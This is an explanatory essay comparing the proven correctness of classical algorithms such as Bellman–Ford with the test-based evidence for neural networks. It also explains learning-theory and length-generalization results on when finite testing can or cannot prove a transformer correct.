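# Why neural networks lack correctness guarantees on algorithmic tasks, and what classical algorithms offer

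## What is a correctness proof, and what does a trained network offer instead?

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as a sorted list or the shortest route on a map. For most textbook algorithms, somebody has proved that the steps give the right answer on every valid input and has set a limit on how many steps they take. An artificial neural network, which can do many of the same jobs, is a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs match known answers on a set of examples. The finished network usually comes with a test score, the percentage of test examples it got right. Both are computer programs, and a network is as deterministic as any sorting routine once its numbers and arithmetic are fixed, but a test score doesn't show that the network is right on every valid input, as a proof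 would.

Proving a program correct requires a specification, which is a precise statement of which outputs are right for each valid input. A specification usually has a precondition, which lists what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which lists what must hold afterwards. Veličković and Blundell (2021) use sorting as their example in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. The precondition is that the input is a finite list of integers in memory that the program may modify, and the postcondition is that this memory holds the same integers in ascending order. Without the words "the same integers", a program that overwrote the list with zeros would pass.

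A program is partially correct if it produces correct results whenever it terminates (Manna and Pnueli, 1975, *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*). Even a program that runs forever on every input meets this definition. Total correctness also requires that the program always terminates. A worst-case running time bounds the number of steps the program takes on the least favourable input of each size. Computer scientists write a bound of at most some constant times n², where n is the input size, as O(n²).

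### One proof in full

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from one node of a graph, the source, to every other node. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and here each edge u→v has a length ℓ(u, v) of zero or more. The algorithm keeps an estimate d(v) for each node v. At the start the source has estimate 0 and every other node has infinity. Then, in each round k, every node looks at the edges coming into it and takes the best offer:

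d(v, k) = min( d(v, k−1), min over edges u→v of ( d(u, k−1) + ℓ(u, v) ) )

The estimates are never too low, because every finite estimate is the length of an actual route from the source, which can't be shorter than the shortest route. The initial 0 is the length of the route that stays at the source, and each update extends an existing route by one edge.

The estimates are also low enough. After k rounds, d(v, k) is no more than the length of the shortest route to v that uses at most k edges. This holds for k = 0 because the only route without edges stays at the source. Suppose it holds after k−1 rounds, and take the shortest route to v with at most k edges. If that route uses fewer than k edges, d(v, k−1) was already no more than its length, and estimates never rise. Otherwise, let u be the last node before v. The part of the route ending at u has k−1 edges, so d(u, k−1) is no more than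 the length of that part. In round k, the algorithm compares v's old estimate with d(u, k−1) + ℓ(u, v), which is no more than the length of the whole route, and keeps the smaller number.

On a graph with n nodes, the program can stop after n−1 rounds. A shortest route never needs to visit a node twice, because cutting out the loop removes a length of zero or more, and a route without repeats has at most n−1 edges. After n−1 rounds, each estimate is therefore both at least and at most the true distance, so it is exact. Each round examines each of the m edges once, so the total work is O(mn), and the program always stops because the number of rounds is set in advance. MIT's *Bellman-Ford* notes give essentially this argument and extend it to negative lengths, provided that no loop reachable from the source has a negative total length. One extra pass over the edges detects such a loop.

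An example graph has a source node s, three other nodes a, b and c, and edges s→a of length 4, s→b of length 1, b→a of length 2, a→c of length 1 and b→c of length 5.

| | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Round 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| Round 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, node a's distance estimate becomes 1 + 2 = 3, using the path through b. Node c's estimate reflects this change only in round 3. The best route to c is s→b→a→c, which has three edges, so this graph needs all n−1 = 3 rounds.

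The wording is "no more than" because most real programs overwrite one list of estimates instead of keeping a new one for each round, so an updated estimate can affect others several edges away within a single round. If the program takes the edges in the order s→b, b→a, a→c, all four distances are correct after round 1. University of Washington's *Dynamic Programming II* lecture slides use a similar case to refute the claim that the estimate after round k equals the best route of at most k edges. Equality does hold for the round-by-round version above, which University of Illinois' *Algorithms & Models of Computation* (2020) uses for its analysis.

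### What the proof leaves out

The theorem is about numbers and steps on paper. A running program also depends on somebody's code, on the compiler that translates it, and on a chip whose integers have a largest value. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described what can go wrong. Binary search looks up a value in a sorted list by checking the middle entry and discarding half the list, over and over. Jon Bentley had proved a version correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, and Bloch had written a similar one for the standard library of the Java language. Both contained the same bug, in the line that finds the middle:

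`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Java's ordinary integers stop at 2³¹ − 1, a little over two billion. If low + high exceeds that, the sum wraps round to a negative number and the program crashes. This can happen once a list has 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, a size that was hard to imagine in the 1980s. The Java version had been in the library for about nine years when it broke someone's program. Writing `low + ((high - low) / 2)` avoids the overflow.

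Bentley's reasoning was sound for integers with no upper limit, but Java's integers have one. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969), one of the founding papers on program proofs, had already addressed overflow by requiring the prover to choose an axiom for the result of adding one to the largest integer. Overflow can also affect Bellman–Ford code. If a programmer stores "infinity" as the largest integer and then adds an edge length to it, the result can be a negative distance. Bloch concluded that programmers must test as well as prove. Still, the faulty part of such a proof is an assumption that one can write in a line and check against the machine.

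### What a neural network is

The basic unit of a neural network multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Many units side by side make a layer, and the output of one layer feeds the next. To train the network, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. A procedure called gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The engineers then run the network on examples they held back from training and report the share it gets right, called the test accuracy.

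For problems on graphs the usual design is a message-passing network. Each node holds a state, a short list of numbers, and in every round it updates that state from the states of its neighbours:

h(v, k) = U( h(v, k−1), max over edges u→v of M( h(v, k−1), h(u, k−1), ℓ(u, v) ) )

M and U are small networks with trainable weights, and the max picks the largest value in each position of the list. The formula has the same structure as the Bellman–Ford update. The state h replaces the estimate d, M replaces "add the edge length", and the max replaces the min, which is equivalent if the network stores distances with a minus sign. But the formula doesn't force M to add, so M has to learn this in training.

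In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), Veličković, Ying and colleagues trained networks of this kind on graphs of 20 nodes, penalising errors in the distances and in each node's predecessor (the previous node on its shortest route) at every round. On new graphs, the best version predicted the final predecessor correctly for 96.84% of nodes at 20 nodes, 93.88% at 50 and 88.79% at 100. The same design, trained on the predecessors without the intermediate distances, got 78.84% at 100. Later designs do far better, but the evidence typically still takes this form, an accuracy measured on new graphs.

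The transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, a step in every layer called attention scores the relevance of the positions available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of those positions' contents. This amounts to message passing in which the scores determine how much each neighbour counts.

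### Why train a network on a solved problem?

Neural algorithmic reasoning is the field that trains networks to carry out the steps of an algorithm in their own internal computation, rather than calling the algorithm as an ordinary program would. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor* (He, Nerem and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar working definition. The obvious objection is that the algorithm already exists, is faster and is always right. In *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Petar Veličković recalls a referee who was "not sure that this research should even exist". He concedes that if the goal is only to execute an algorithm such as Bellman–Ford, no network will do better than the algorithm itself.

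A trained network can offer a way to work from raw data. A route planner has noisy traffic data, from which someone must estimate a travel time for each road before a classical algorithm can run. The algorithm then treats those estimates as exact and returns, in Veličković and Blundell's words, "a perfect solution, but in a potentially useless setup". They propose first training an encoder f, a processor P and a decoder g on artificial graphs x̄ until g(P(f(x̄))) ≈ A(x̄), where A is the classical algorithm. New networks that read raw data and produce the desired output then replace f and g, and are trained on real examples while P stays fixed. P passes long lists of numbers from step to step, so the traffic data need not be reduced to one number per road. The whole system is also end-to-end trainable, meaning that gradient descent can use errors in the final answer to adjust the network that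 reads the data. A classical algorithm in the middle tends to prevent this, because a tiny change to one road's travel time usually leaves the chosen route unchanged.

Speed can also be a reason to use a trained network. Veličković describes a neural network that proposes settings for computer networks, a task for which exact solvers can be very slow. It ran up to 490 times faster than the best previous method on some configurations and satisfied over 90% of the required constraints on average. Because it can miss some constraints, its output is useful only to an engineer who will check it.

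This case for the field is reasonable, but the ≈ sign matters because the theorem about A does not carry over to something that only approximately equals A. He and colleagues, who work in the field, advise against using its methods where classical ones already give efficient and verifiable solutions, or where the stakes are high enough to require certificates (extra output that lets a simple checker confirm an answer). They add that if end-to-end training is the only motive, methods for passing a training signal through an ordinary solver may be more direct.

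### The CLRS benchmark and its hints

Most results in the field refer to *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022), which covers thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and is named after the initials of the textbook's authors. Its code runs each algorithm on random inputs and records the execution. The benchmark excludes problems with no known efficient solution. It also excludes tasks whose answer is a number, so for Bellman–Ford it scores each node's predecessor, not its distance. The standard set-up trains on 1,000 runs with inputs of 16 items and tests on inputs of 64. Success at the larger size is called length generalization. A later version, *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), presents the same thirty algorithms as text for language models.

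The records include hints, the intermediate states of the algorithm, which a network can learn to predict along with the final answer. For Bellman–Ford, the hints include the estimates after each round, shown as rows in the table above. For insertion sort on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, they mark which item the algorithm is moving and which slot it goes into. All sorting algorithms give identical outputs, so only the hints distinguish insertion sort from the rest. During training, the 2022 networks received the true hint at each step of the algorithm with probability one half, but in the test they had to continue from their own predictions.

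On inputs of 16 items, the message-passing network scored above 90% on nearly all the tasks. At 64 items, the best of the five designs averaged 50.84%. The gap has since narrowed a great deal. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports an average of 97.20% at 64 items for a single network trained on all thirty tasks without hints, against 96.64% for FloydNet, the strongest previously published model. Matching the hints is further but limited evidence. *FloydNet* (2026) reports internal states that lined up with the reference algorithm's intermediate values on one task, but notes that this does not by itself establish faithful execution.

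### Three kinds of assurance

A measured accuracy, such as that 97.20%, is the percentage of test inputs the network answered correctly, and it describes only those inputs.

A probabilistic bound covers untested inputs, but only if they come from the same source as the tested ones. For example, we might be able to say with 95% confidence that a network errs on fewer than 1% of the 64-node graphs that a particular generator produces. The confidence is not 100% because the test sample may have been unusually easy. The bound allows for some errors but doesn't identify which graphs the network gets wrong.

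Bellman–Ford has a proof of correctness for all inputs. The proof doesn't depend on where the graph comes from and allows no errors, so it holds even for a graph that an adversary picked. This is a worst-case guarantee, which testing on a sample cannot establish when the set of valid inputs is unlimited. He and colleagues find few guarantees so far on correctness, generalization or failure modes, and they want authors in the field to state which grade of guarantee they seek.

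Some neural networks can be proved correct, as an example built from the message-passing formula shows. Let each node's state be the negative of its current distance estimate, with some number larger than any route length standing in for infinity. Weights of 1, −1 and 0 make M return h(u, k−1) − ℓ(u, v). Let U return the larger of its two inputs, which a small network can do exactly. The result is Bellman–Ford with the signs reversed, and the proof above applies to it line by line, given exact arithmetic. Similarly, Mohsenvand set an attention layer's weights by hand for the card game SET, and the layer is exact on tables of every size when it reads only its best-scoring candidates.

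Training searches for such weights by lowering a loss on examples, and nearby weights can have almost as low a loss. Suppose training set the multiplier of h(u, k−1) to 0.99 instead of the exact rule's 1. On the four-node graph, the network would still choose every predecessor correctly. But each further edge shrinks everything before it by 1%, so the first edge of a three-edge route counts at 98% of its length and the first edge of a hundred-edge route at 37%. The network therefore underestimates long routes, and on a large enough graph it gets some comparison wrong. Under special conditions training does recover an exact rule, as in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which covers Bellman–Ford. In general, as He and colleagues stress, a network that can express an algorithm may not learn it. One of the thirty tasks for Mohsenvand's own network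 is an example, since building an optimal search tree needs a recurrence that gradient descent does not find.

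## Why can test results not prove a network correct on every input?

Suppose a trained network answers every test example correctly. If its true error rate is p, the chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons keep this rule in mind, for n above 30, when a report lists no complications.

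By this rule, 3,000 tests without a failure support an error rate of at most one in a thousand. A bound of one in a billion, the kind of rate that matters in aviation, takes three billion such tests, and no number of tests brings the bound to zero. Like any probabilistic bound, it applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests, so a network that passes on 3,000 random graphs of 64 nodes may still fail on most graphs of 65 nodes, or on 64-node graphs of real roads. The tests must also be fresh, because if engineers keep adjusting a network until it passes a particular set of n tests, those no longer count as n independent tests.

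Testing can prove a network correct when there are few enough valid inputs to try them all. An adder for two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test. Sorting and shortest-route problems have infinitely many possible inputs if their size is unlimited.

### Approximate and exact learning

Learning theory gives a similar guarantee about training. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes it, a learner is given labelled examples from some distribution and must produce a rule that makes few mistakes on new inputs from the same distribution. "Approximately" allows for those few mistakes, and "probably" allows for the chance that the learner fails because its examples were unrepresentative.

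A low error rate often takes relatively few examples to achieve. Linear classifiers, for example, add up d weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold. If the true rule is a linear classifier, then a learned one that fits n examples perfectly has an error rate that shrinks roughly like d·log(n)/n, whatever the distribution of inputs. Inputs that are rare in training are just as rare afterwards, so mistakes on them add little to the error rate.

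Exact learning requires the right answer on every valid input. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) take the term from Dana Angluin's 1988 work and argue that AI systems meant to reason deductively should aim for exact learning. They point out that being right on every input is the same as doing well under every possible input distribution, because if a network gets even one input wrong, some distribution puts all its weight on that input.

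Learning a rule that is correct on every input can require far more examples than learning one that is correct on almost every input. Consider two rules for strings of d bits. One always answers 0, and the other answers 1 on the all-zeros string and 0 on everything else. Both fit a set of random examples perfectly until the all-zeros string appears, which takes on the order of 2ᵈ examples, or about 10³⁰ for d = 100. A learner that picks the wrong rule errs on only one string, so it is still almost perfect by the PAC standard.

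In that example the learner sees only one kind of answer for a very long time, but the problem can also arise when yes and no are equally common. György and colleagues compare the rules "left ≥ right" and "left > right" for two m-bit numbers. The rules differ only on ties, which occur in a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of random pairs, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32-bit numbers. This difference matters in bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through a list, swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, until a pass makes no swaps. If it tests for "left > right" it always finishes, but with "left ≥ right" it runs forever on any list that contains two equal items.

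György and colleagues also prove a general limit. Let q be the smallest probability that any two candidate rules disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2q) random examples, every learner has at least one candidate rule that it would fail to identify at least a quarter of the time if that rule were the true one. A learner built to output "≥" regardless of the data would avoid this limit on that one task, but ordinary training is not biased this way. Swapping the two numbers and flipping every answer turns "≥" into ">", and gradient descent on a standard layered network treats the two versions alike. Such a network therefore needs on the order of 2ᵐ random examples to learn "≥" reliably.

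A learner can need far fewer examples when they are carefully chosen than when they are random. For any linear classifier on d bits, one particular learner, the maximum-margin classifier, can recover the rule exactly from a suitable set of at most 2d + 2 examples. Two 32-bit numbers have 64 bits in total, so at most 130 examples are needed instead of billions. But choosing them requires already knowing the rule, and they suffice only because this learner considers only linear rules. György and colleagues expect a neural network trained on the same 130 examples to do very poorly.

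A finite set of tests can prove a program correct on every input only if we also know some restriction on what the program could be. Otherwise, the program might be a table of the tested answers that returns nonsense for every other input.

### Gold's theorem

Even an endless supply of examples would not remove the need for a restriction. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives examples one at a time, in an order that eventually covers every input, and guesses a program after each one. It learns in the limit if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles on a program that is right on every input. Gold proved that no single learner can do this for every computable function, meaning every function that some program computes, finishing on every input.

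For any given learner, the proof constructs a computable function that the learner fails to learn. The learner receives the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, each with the answer 0. The function that stays at 0 forever is computable, so a successful learner must at some point guess a program that predicts 0 for the next input. The proof makes that next answer 1, then returns to answering 0 until the learner again predicts 0, and repeats the process. A program can compute these answers by simulating the learner and searching for the same moments, so the function is computable, but the learner's guess is wrong infinitely often.

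This result does not rule out learning for neural networks of a fixed design. Gold also showed that a learner can succeed if a computer can list all the candidate programs and each of them always finishes. The learner guesses the first program on the list that fits all the examples so far. Networks whose weights have finitely many digits can be listed this way.

Extra information about the function can also help. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, prove that input–output examples are enough if the function is known to be computable in polynomial time. For computable functions in general, examples are enough if each comes with a rough upper limit on the computation's running time. A record of every symbol the machine reads and writes is also enough, although no computable function of the machine bounds how much of this data a learner needs. The learners in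 these proofs search through all machines in order of size, and the effort grows faster than exponentially with the size of the correct machine.

Even where learning in the limit is possible, the learner can't tell when it has settled on the right program, because an earlier wrong guess could also have fitted everything it had seen. Gold also considered a stricter standard, under which the learner gives no answer until it is certain, then gives a single answer that must be right. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) notes that no learner can meet this standard even for finite sets of strings, because the true set might always contain one more string, longer than any seen so far. The paper shows that the standard becomes achievable for some classes if the learner also knows an upper limit on the size of the true program.

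### How long do the tests have to be?

With such a size limit, testing can prove a network correct if the tests cover every input up to a certain length. Chen and colleagues call this length the length complexity. For programs of size at most c, it is the smallest N such that any two programs that compute different functions differ on some input of length N or less. So if a network and its reference algorithm both belong to this class and agree on every input up to length N, they agree on all inputs.

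Testing can prove that two finite automata agree on every input if we know a limit on how many states they have. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and remembers only which state it is in. If two automata with at most c states each differ on any string, they differ on one of length at most 2c − 2. Two ten-state automata that agree on all strings of up to 18 symbols therefore agree on every string. With a two-letter alphabet, there are 524,287 strings to check, which a laptop can do in seconds.

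The length N always exists. There are finitely many programs of size at most c, so there are finitely many pairs that compute different functions. Each such pair has a shortest input on which the two programs differ, and N is the length of the longest of these inputs. But a tester has to know N or an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues prove that a program can calculate such a bound from c if and only if another program can decide, for any two candidates, whether they compute the same function.

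If we can calculate a bound N(c), we can decide whether two programs of size at most c are equivalent by running both on every input up to length N(c). If they never differ, they are equivalent. Conversely, if we can decide equivalence, we can calculate N(c). We list all the programs of size at most c and discard the equivalent pairs. For each remaining pair, we try longer and longer inputs until the two programs differ, as they eventually must. N(c) is the greatest input length this takes.

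If equivalence is undecidable for some class, no calculable amount of testing can prove its members correct. Chen and colleagues give context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages, as an example. They found bounds for one-layer transformers and a restricted form of two-layer transformers, but left the general case open.

### Why transformers have no computable bound

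*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) settles the general case by proving that no computable bound exists, even for two layers. The proof uses C-RASP, a small formal language for the kind of counting that transformers can do. An attention step that weights every position equally computes an average, from which a network can tell how often something has occurred so far.

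A C-RASP formula accepts or rejects a string. It can check which letter is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, compare the result with a constant, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". For example, #a > #b at the end of a string means that the string has more a's than b's. A formula can check that brackets match and are never nested more than four deep by requiring that opening brackets minus closing brackets stay between 0 and 4 at every position and equal 0 at the end. This formula has depth two because it counts the positions where the difference between two other counts is out of range. Depth in C-RASP corresponds to the number of layers in a transformer.

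The proof converts a problem known to be unsolvable into a question about C-RASP. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation whose solutions must be whole numbers, such as x² − 61y² = 1. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP formula that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution.

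They first break the equation into small equations of three types. A string then encodes a solution by containing as many x's as the value of x, as many y's as the value of y, and so on.

| Equation | Strings that encode it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x = c | exactly c copies of x | xxx for x = 3 |
| x + y = z | as many z's as x's and y's together | xyyzzz for 1 + 2 = 3 |
| x · y = z | the x's, then one block for each y, with as many z's in a block as there are x's | xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY for 2 · 3 = 6 |

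Multiplication is the hard case, because a formula can add, subtract and compare counts but can't multiply them. The capital letters, which don't count towards the solution, make multiplication possible. The formula requires y and Y to alternate, and allows z only before a y and Z only before a Y. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. Together, these conditions mean that each y is preceded by a new block of z's, with as many z's as there are x's. The total number of z's is therefore the number of x's times the number of y's.

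To combine the small equations, the formula takes their strings as one input, placed one after another and separated by $ signs. It identifies each segment by counting the $ signs before it, and checks that each variable has the same value wherever it appears. It accepts a string only if the string encodes a solution to the whole equation.

A program that could decide whether a C-RASP formula accepts at least one string would therefore solve Hilbert's question, so no such program exists. Equivalence is also undecidable, because a formula accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects every string. The result of Chen and colleagues then implies that there is no computable bound on the length of the tests.

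A fairly short formula can encode the equation x² − 61y² = 1, whose smallest solution with y ≥ 1 has x = 1,766,319,049. The first string the formula accepts has more than 3 × 10¹⁸ letters, because it must write out x² using one letter per unit. On every shorter string, the formula gives the same answer as one that rejects everything. Other equations have far larger smallest solutions relative to their length, and no computable function of that length bounds how large those solutions can be.

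### What this means for real transformers

The theorem covers transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, where precision grows with input length. Yang and colleagues conclude that even with unlimited computing power, and after seeing every string up to some length, no learning algorithm can decide whether such a transformer has seen enough data. The same undecidability rules out a general procedure for determining from their weights whether any two such transformers are equivalent.

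The theorem rules out a general method for knowing when tests suffice, but it covers the whole class, so particular tasks can be much easier. For one-layer formulas, such as #a > #b, Chen and colleagues prove that the required length grows at most with the square of the largest constant in the formula. Training may also still find the right rule, and a person may still prove one particular network correct by studying its weights, as with the hand-built Bellman–Ford network above.

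Yang and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why transformers trained on short strings eventually fail on long ones. In the experiments they cite, some networks trained on lengths up to 50 still worked at 150, and others trained on lengths up to 40 worked at 500, but accuracy always fell eventually. This pattern is consistent with the theorem but doesn't prove that the theorem explains it, since the failures may have come from training by gradient descent.

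The assumption about precision matters more. Real chips use a fixed number of bits inside attention as well, and with that restriction a computable bound on the required test length does exist. Yang and colleagues show that such transformers correspond to C-RASP formulas that can compare a count with a fixed threshold, as in "at least 1,000 a's", but can't subtract one count from another, so they can't express "more a's than b's". The required test length for these networks is at most exponential in their size.

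In the worst case, the input length needed to distinguish two networks grows exponentially with their bits of precision. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognise strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. With 32 bits, it gives the same answer as a network that always outputs no on every string shorter than about 4.3 billion letters.

Testing every exponentially long string would also take a doubly exponential number of tests. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduce this to a single exponential. They prove that any two different formulas of this kind differ on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a, repeated 4 billion times, then b". It is therefore enough to test the strings with short descriptions, although some of them are still extremely long.

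Transformers are notoriously bad at telling whether a string has an even number of a's. If the string may contain at most k a's, a formula for the task exists for every k, so researchers expected transformers to succeed on long strings. In experiments, however, they fail even at k = 50. The new bound on the number of examples needed may help explain this, because it grows exponentially with k for this task. For the simpler task of checking whether there are more than k a's, the bound grows only polynomially, and transformers did much better on tasks of that sort in experiments by Zetzsche and colleagues. Both bounds are upper limits on the number of examples needed, so they are consistent with the failures but don't prove them unavoidable.

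### Agreement up to length C

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on every string up to a certain length C, they agree on every string. The paper gives C in terms of the number of layers, the width, the alphabet and the set of numbers the arithmetic can represent.

The proof runs both networks side by side and uses an automaton to track whether they have disagreed yet. In a fixed-precision transformer without position signals, information that has entered the network's memory of the string can't be removed. Each letter therefore either leaves the automaton's state unchanged or moves it to a state it has not been in before. In any string on which the networks disagree, the letters that leave the state unchanged can be deleted, and the remaining letters lead through the same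 states to the same disagreement. The number of remaining letters is at most the length of the longest possible chain of state changes, which is at most C.

In principle, then, a finite test can prove such a network correct, but the number of strings to test grows exponentially with C. For an alphabet of two letters, there are 2^(C+1) − 1 strings of length up to C. The table uses small values of C chosen for illustration and assumes a million tests per second.

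| C | Number of strings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 million | 2 seconds |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion | 25 days |
| 60 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 73,000 years |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁶ years |

Testing takes much longer with larger alphabets. With the ten digits, even C = 20 would take about 3.5 million years, and C for a practical network is probably far greater than any value in the table. Henry and colleagues show that any bound on the chain of state changes must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the arithmetic can represent. They say that at full precision their constants are too large to give realistic numbers.

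Random testing is practical, and Henry and colleagues extend the 3/n rule to strings longer than those tested. They prove that if two such networks disagree on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to a certain length K, they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. With two letters, C = 20 and ε = 0.001, their formula gives K = 90. So 3,000 random strings of up to 90 letters without a disagreement would give 95% confidence in an error rate below 0.3% at all greater lengths. But the guarantee still allows errors, and it applies only to strings picked uniformly at random, which real inputs seldom resemble.

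### Longer examples or more of them?

Henry and colleagues also use this analysis to give advice on training. They ask how many random examples of length up to K an idealised learner, which fits all its training examples perfectly, needs to be accurate on longer strings. In the worst case, only one specific letter at each step moves the automaton forward. With an alphabet of s letters, a random letter does this with probability 1/s, and an example is fully informative only if it contains C such steps. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the probability that a random example contains those C steps.

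For two letters and C = 20, this chance works out as follows.

| Training length K | Chance of at least 20 forward steps | Examples needed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 1,000,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 490 | 490 |
| 30 | 1 in 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 56% | 1.8 |

Doubling the length from 20 to 40 thus cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of more than 500,000. Beyond 40, extra length hardly helps, and adding examples helps more. Below length C, the theory gives no guarantee, no matter how many examples are used.

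Henry and colleagues tested these predictions on transformers trained in the ordinary way, keeping only the runs that reached perfect training accuracy. In one task, the network had to detect whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. A uniformly random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, and collecting the full set takes about 50 letters on average. As predicted, training on longer strings sharply reduced the number of examples needed for good accuracy at five times the training length. Tasks that require a larger network to express needed both longer examples and more of them. The size of the trained network mattered much less than the theory allows for, so the bounds are probably pessimistic about its effect.

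For classical algorithms, the main limitation is that the lemma compares two fixed-precision transformers, so it applies only if such a transformer can compute the reference algorithm. Many simple algorithms do not meet this condition. A program with one counter can determine whether a string has more a's than b's, but no fixed-precision transformer of the kind Henry and colleagues study can do so for strings of every length. Even if such a network is correct on every string up to some length, it will be wrong on some longer string.

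## Why do trained networks depart from the algorithm they imitate?

Even when a network could run an algorithm exactly, as the hand-built Bellman–Ford network does, training often produces different weights that do about as well on the training examples. The difference shows up on inputs that are longer, deeper or more regular than those examples. Researchers have traced such failures to several causes, and more than one can affect the same network.

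### Shortcuts to the answer

Hints are supposed to make a network follow an algorithm's steps, but a network can reach a low loss on the final answer without following them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, looked for this in the CLRS benchmark's baseline network. They trained it on insertion sort with lists of 16 items and recorded the answer loss and hint loss separately. The answer loss fell quickly, but the hint loss hardly moved, and the network's accuracy on a representative hint stayed low from the first step to the last.

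Mylonas and Spyropoulos then checked how early the answer is present inside the network. A component called a decoder normally turns the nodes' states into the final answer after the last step. They applied it after every step, on 64 lists. The decoder produced a fully sorted list in 5 cases after step 2, 13 after step 3, 32 after step 4 and 52 by step 10. Insertion sort itself places one item per step, and it finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

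A faster route exists because this network connects every item to every other. The benchmark's target output is each item's predecessor in the sorted order, meaning the largest item smaller than it. A node connected to all the others could in principle find this in one round by taking a maximum. Mylonas and Spyropoulos do not claim to know which procedure their network used, and they ran the decoder at steps where it does not normally run. They also trained the network for only 1,000 weight updates, so longer training might have lowered the hint loss.

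A shortcut can still give good answers. Yandex Research's *Neural algorithmic reasoning without intermediate supervision* argues that copying a sequential algorithm can hold back a network that is better suited to working in parallel. Its networks, trained without hints, scored 98.74% on the benchmark's sorting tasks, against 32% to 80% for a baseline trained with hints. Instead of hints, the training pushed the networks to treat two lists alike if their numbers were in the same relative order, because any comparison-based sorting algorithm takes the same steps on both.

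A network that takes a shortcut loses the algorithm's proof of correctness. The proof for insertion sort relies on the front part of the list being in order after every step. If the network's states contain no such ordered part, the proof does not apply to the network, however high its score.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore designed a second network that has to pass through the algorithm's states. The items form a chain, and each position holds a number and a four-bit code for its current role, such as "the item being inserted" or "the item to its left". After every step, the network rounds its internal state to one of these codes. It also receives the result of each comparison between neighbours as a bit, so it only has to learn which swaps and role changes follow. After training on lists of 16 items, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 items.

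This success also depended on an extra node that gathers information from the whole chain, because a position's neighbours don't show whether an insertion elsewhere in the list has finished. The node was trained to report whether the current insertion was over. Without that training target, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16. The necessary information was still available, but the network did not learn to use it. The 100% scores therefore depended a good deal on what the designers already knew about insertion sort.

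### Attention spreads over too many items

In transformers, longer inputs cause a problem of their own, because attention has to share a fixed total weight among more items. Attention turns scores into weights with a function called softmax, which gives an item with score s a weight of eˢ divided by the sum of the same expression over all items. Suppose the scores of n items differ by at most d. Each of the n − 1 other items then gets at least e⁻ᵈ times the top item's weight, so the top item's own weight is at most

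eᵈ / (eᵈ + n − 1)

For d = 10, this limit falls as follows.

| Number of items n | Largest possible weight on one item |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this dilution eventually happens in any ordinary transformer that attends over its whole input and reads tokens from a finite vocabulary. Under those conditions, d has an upper limit that does not depend on input length.

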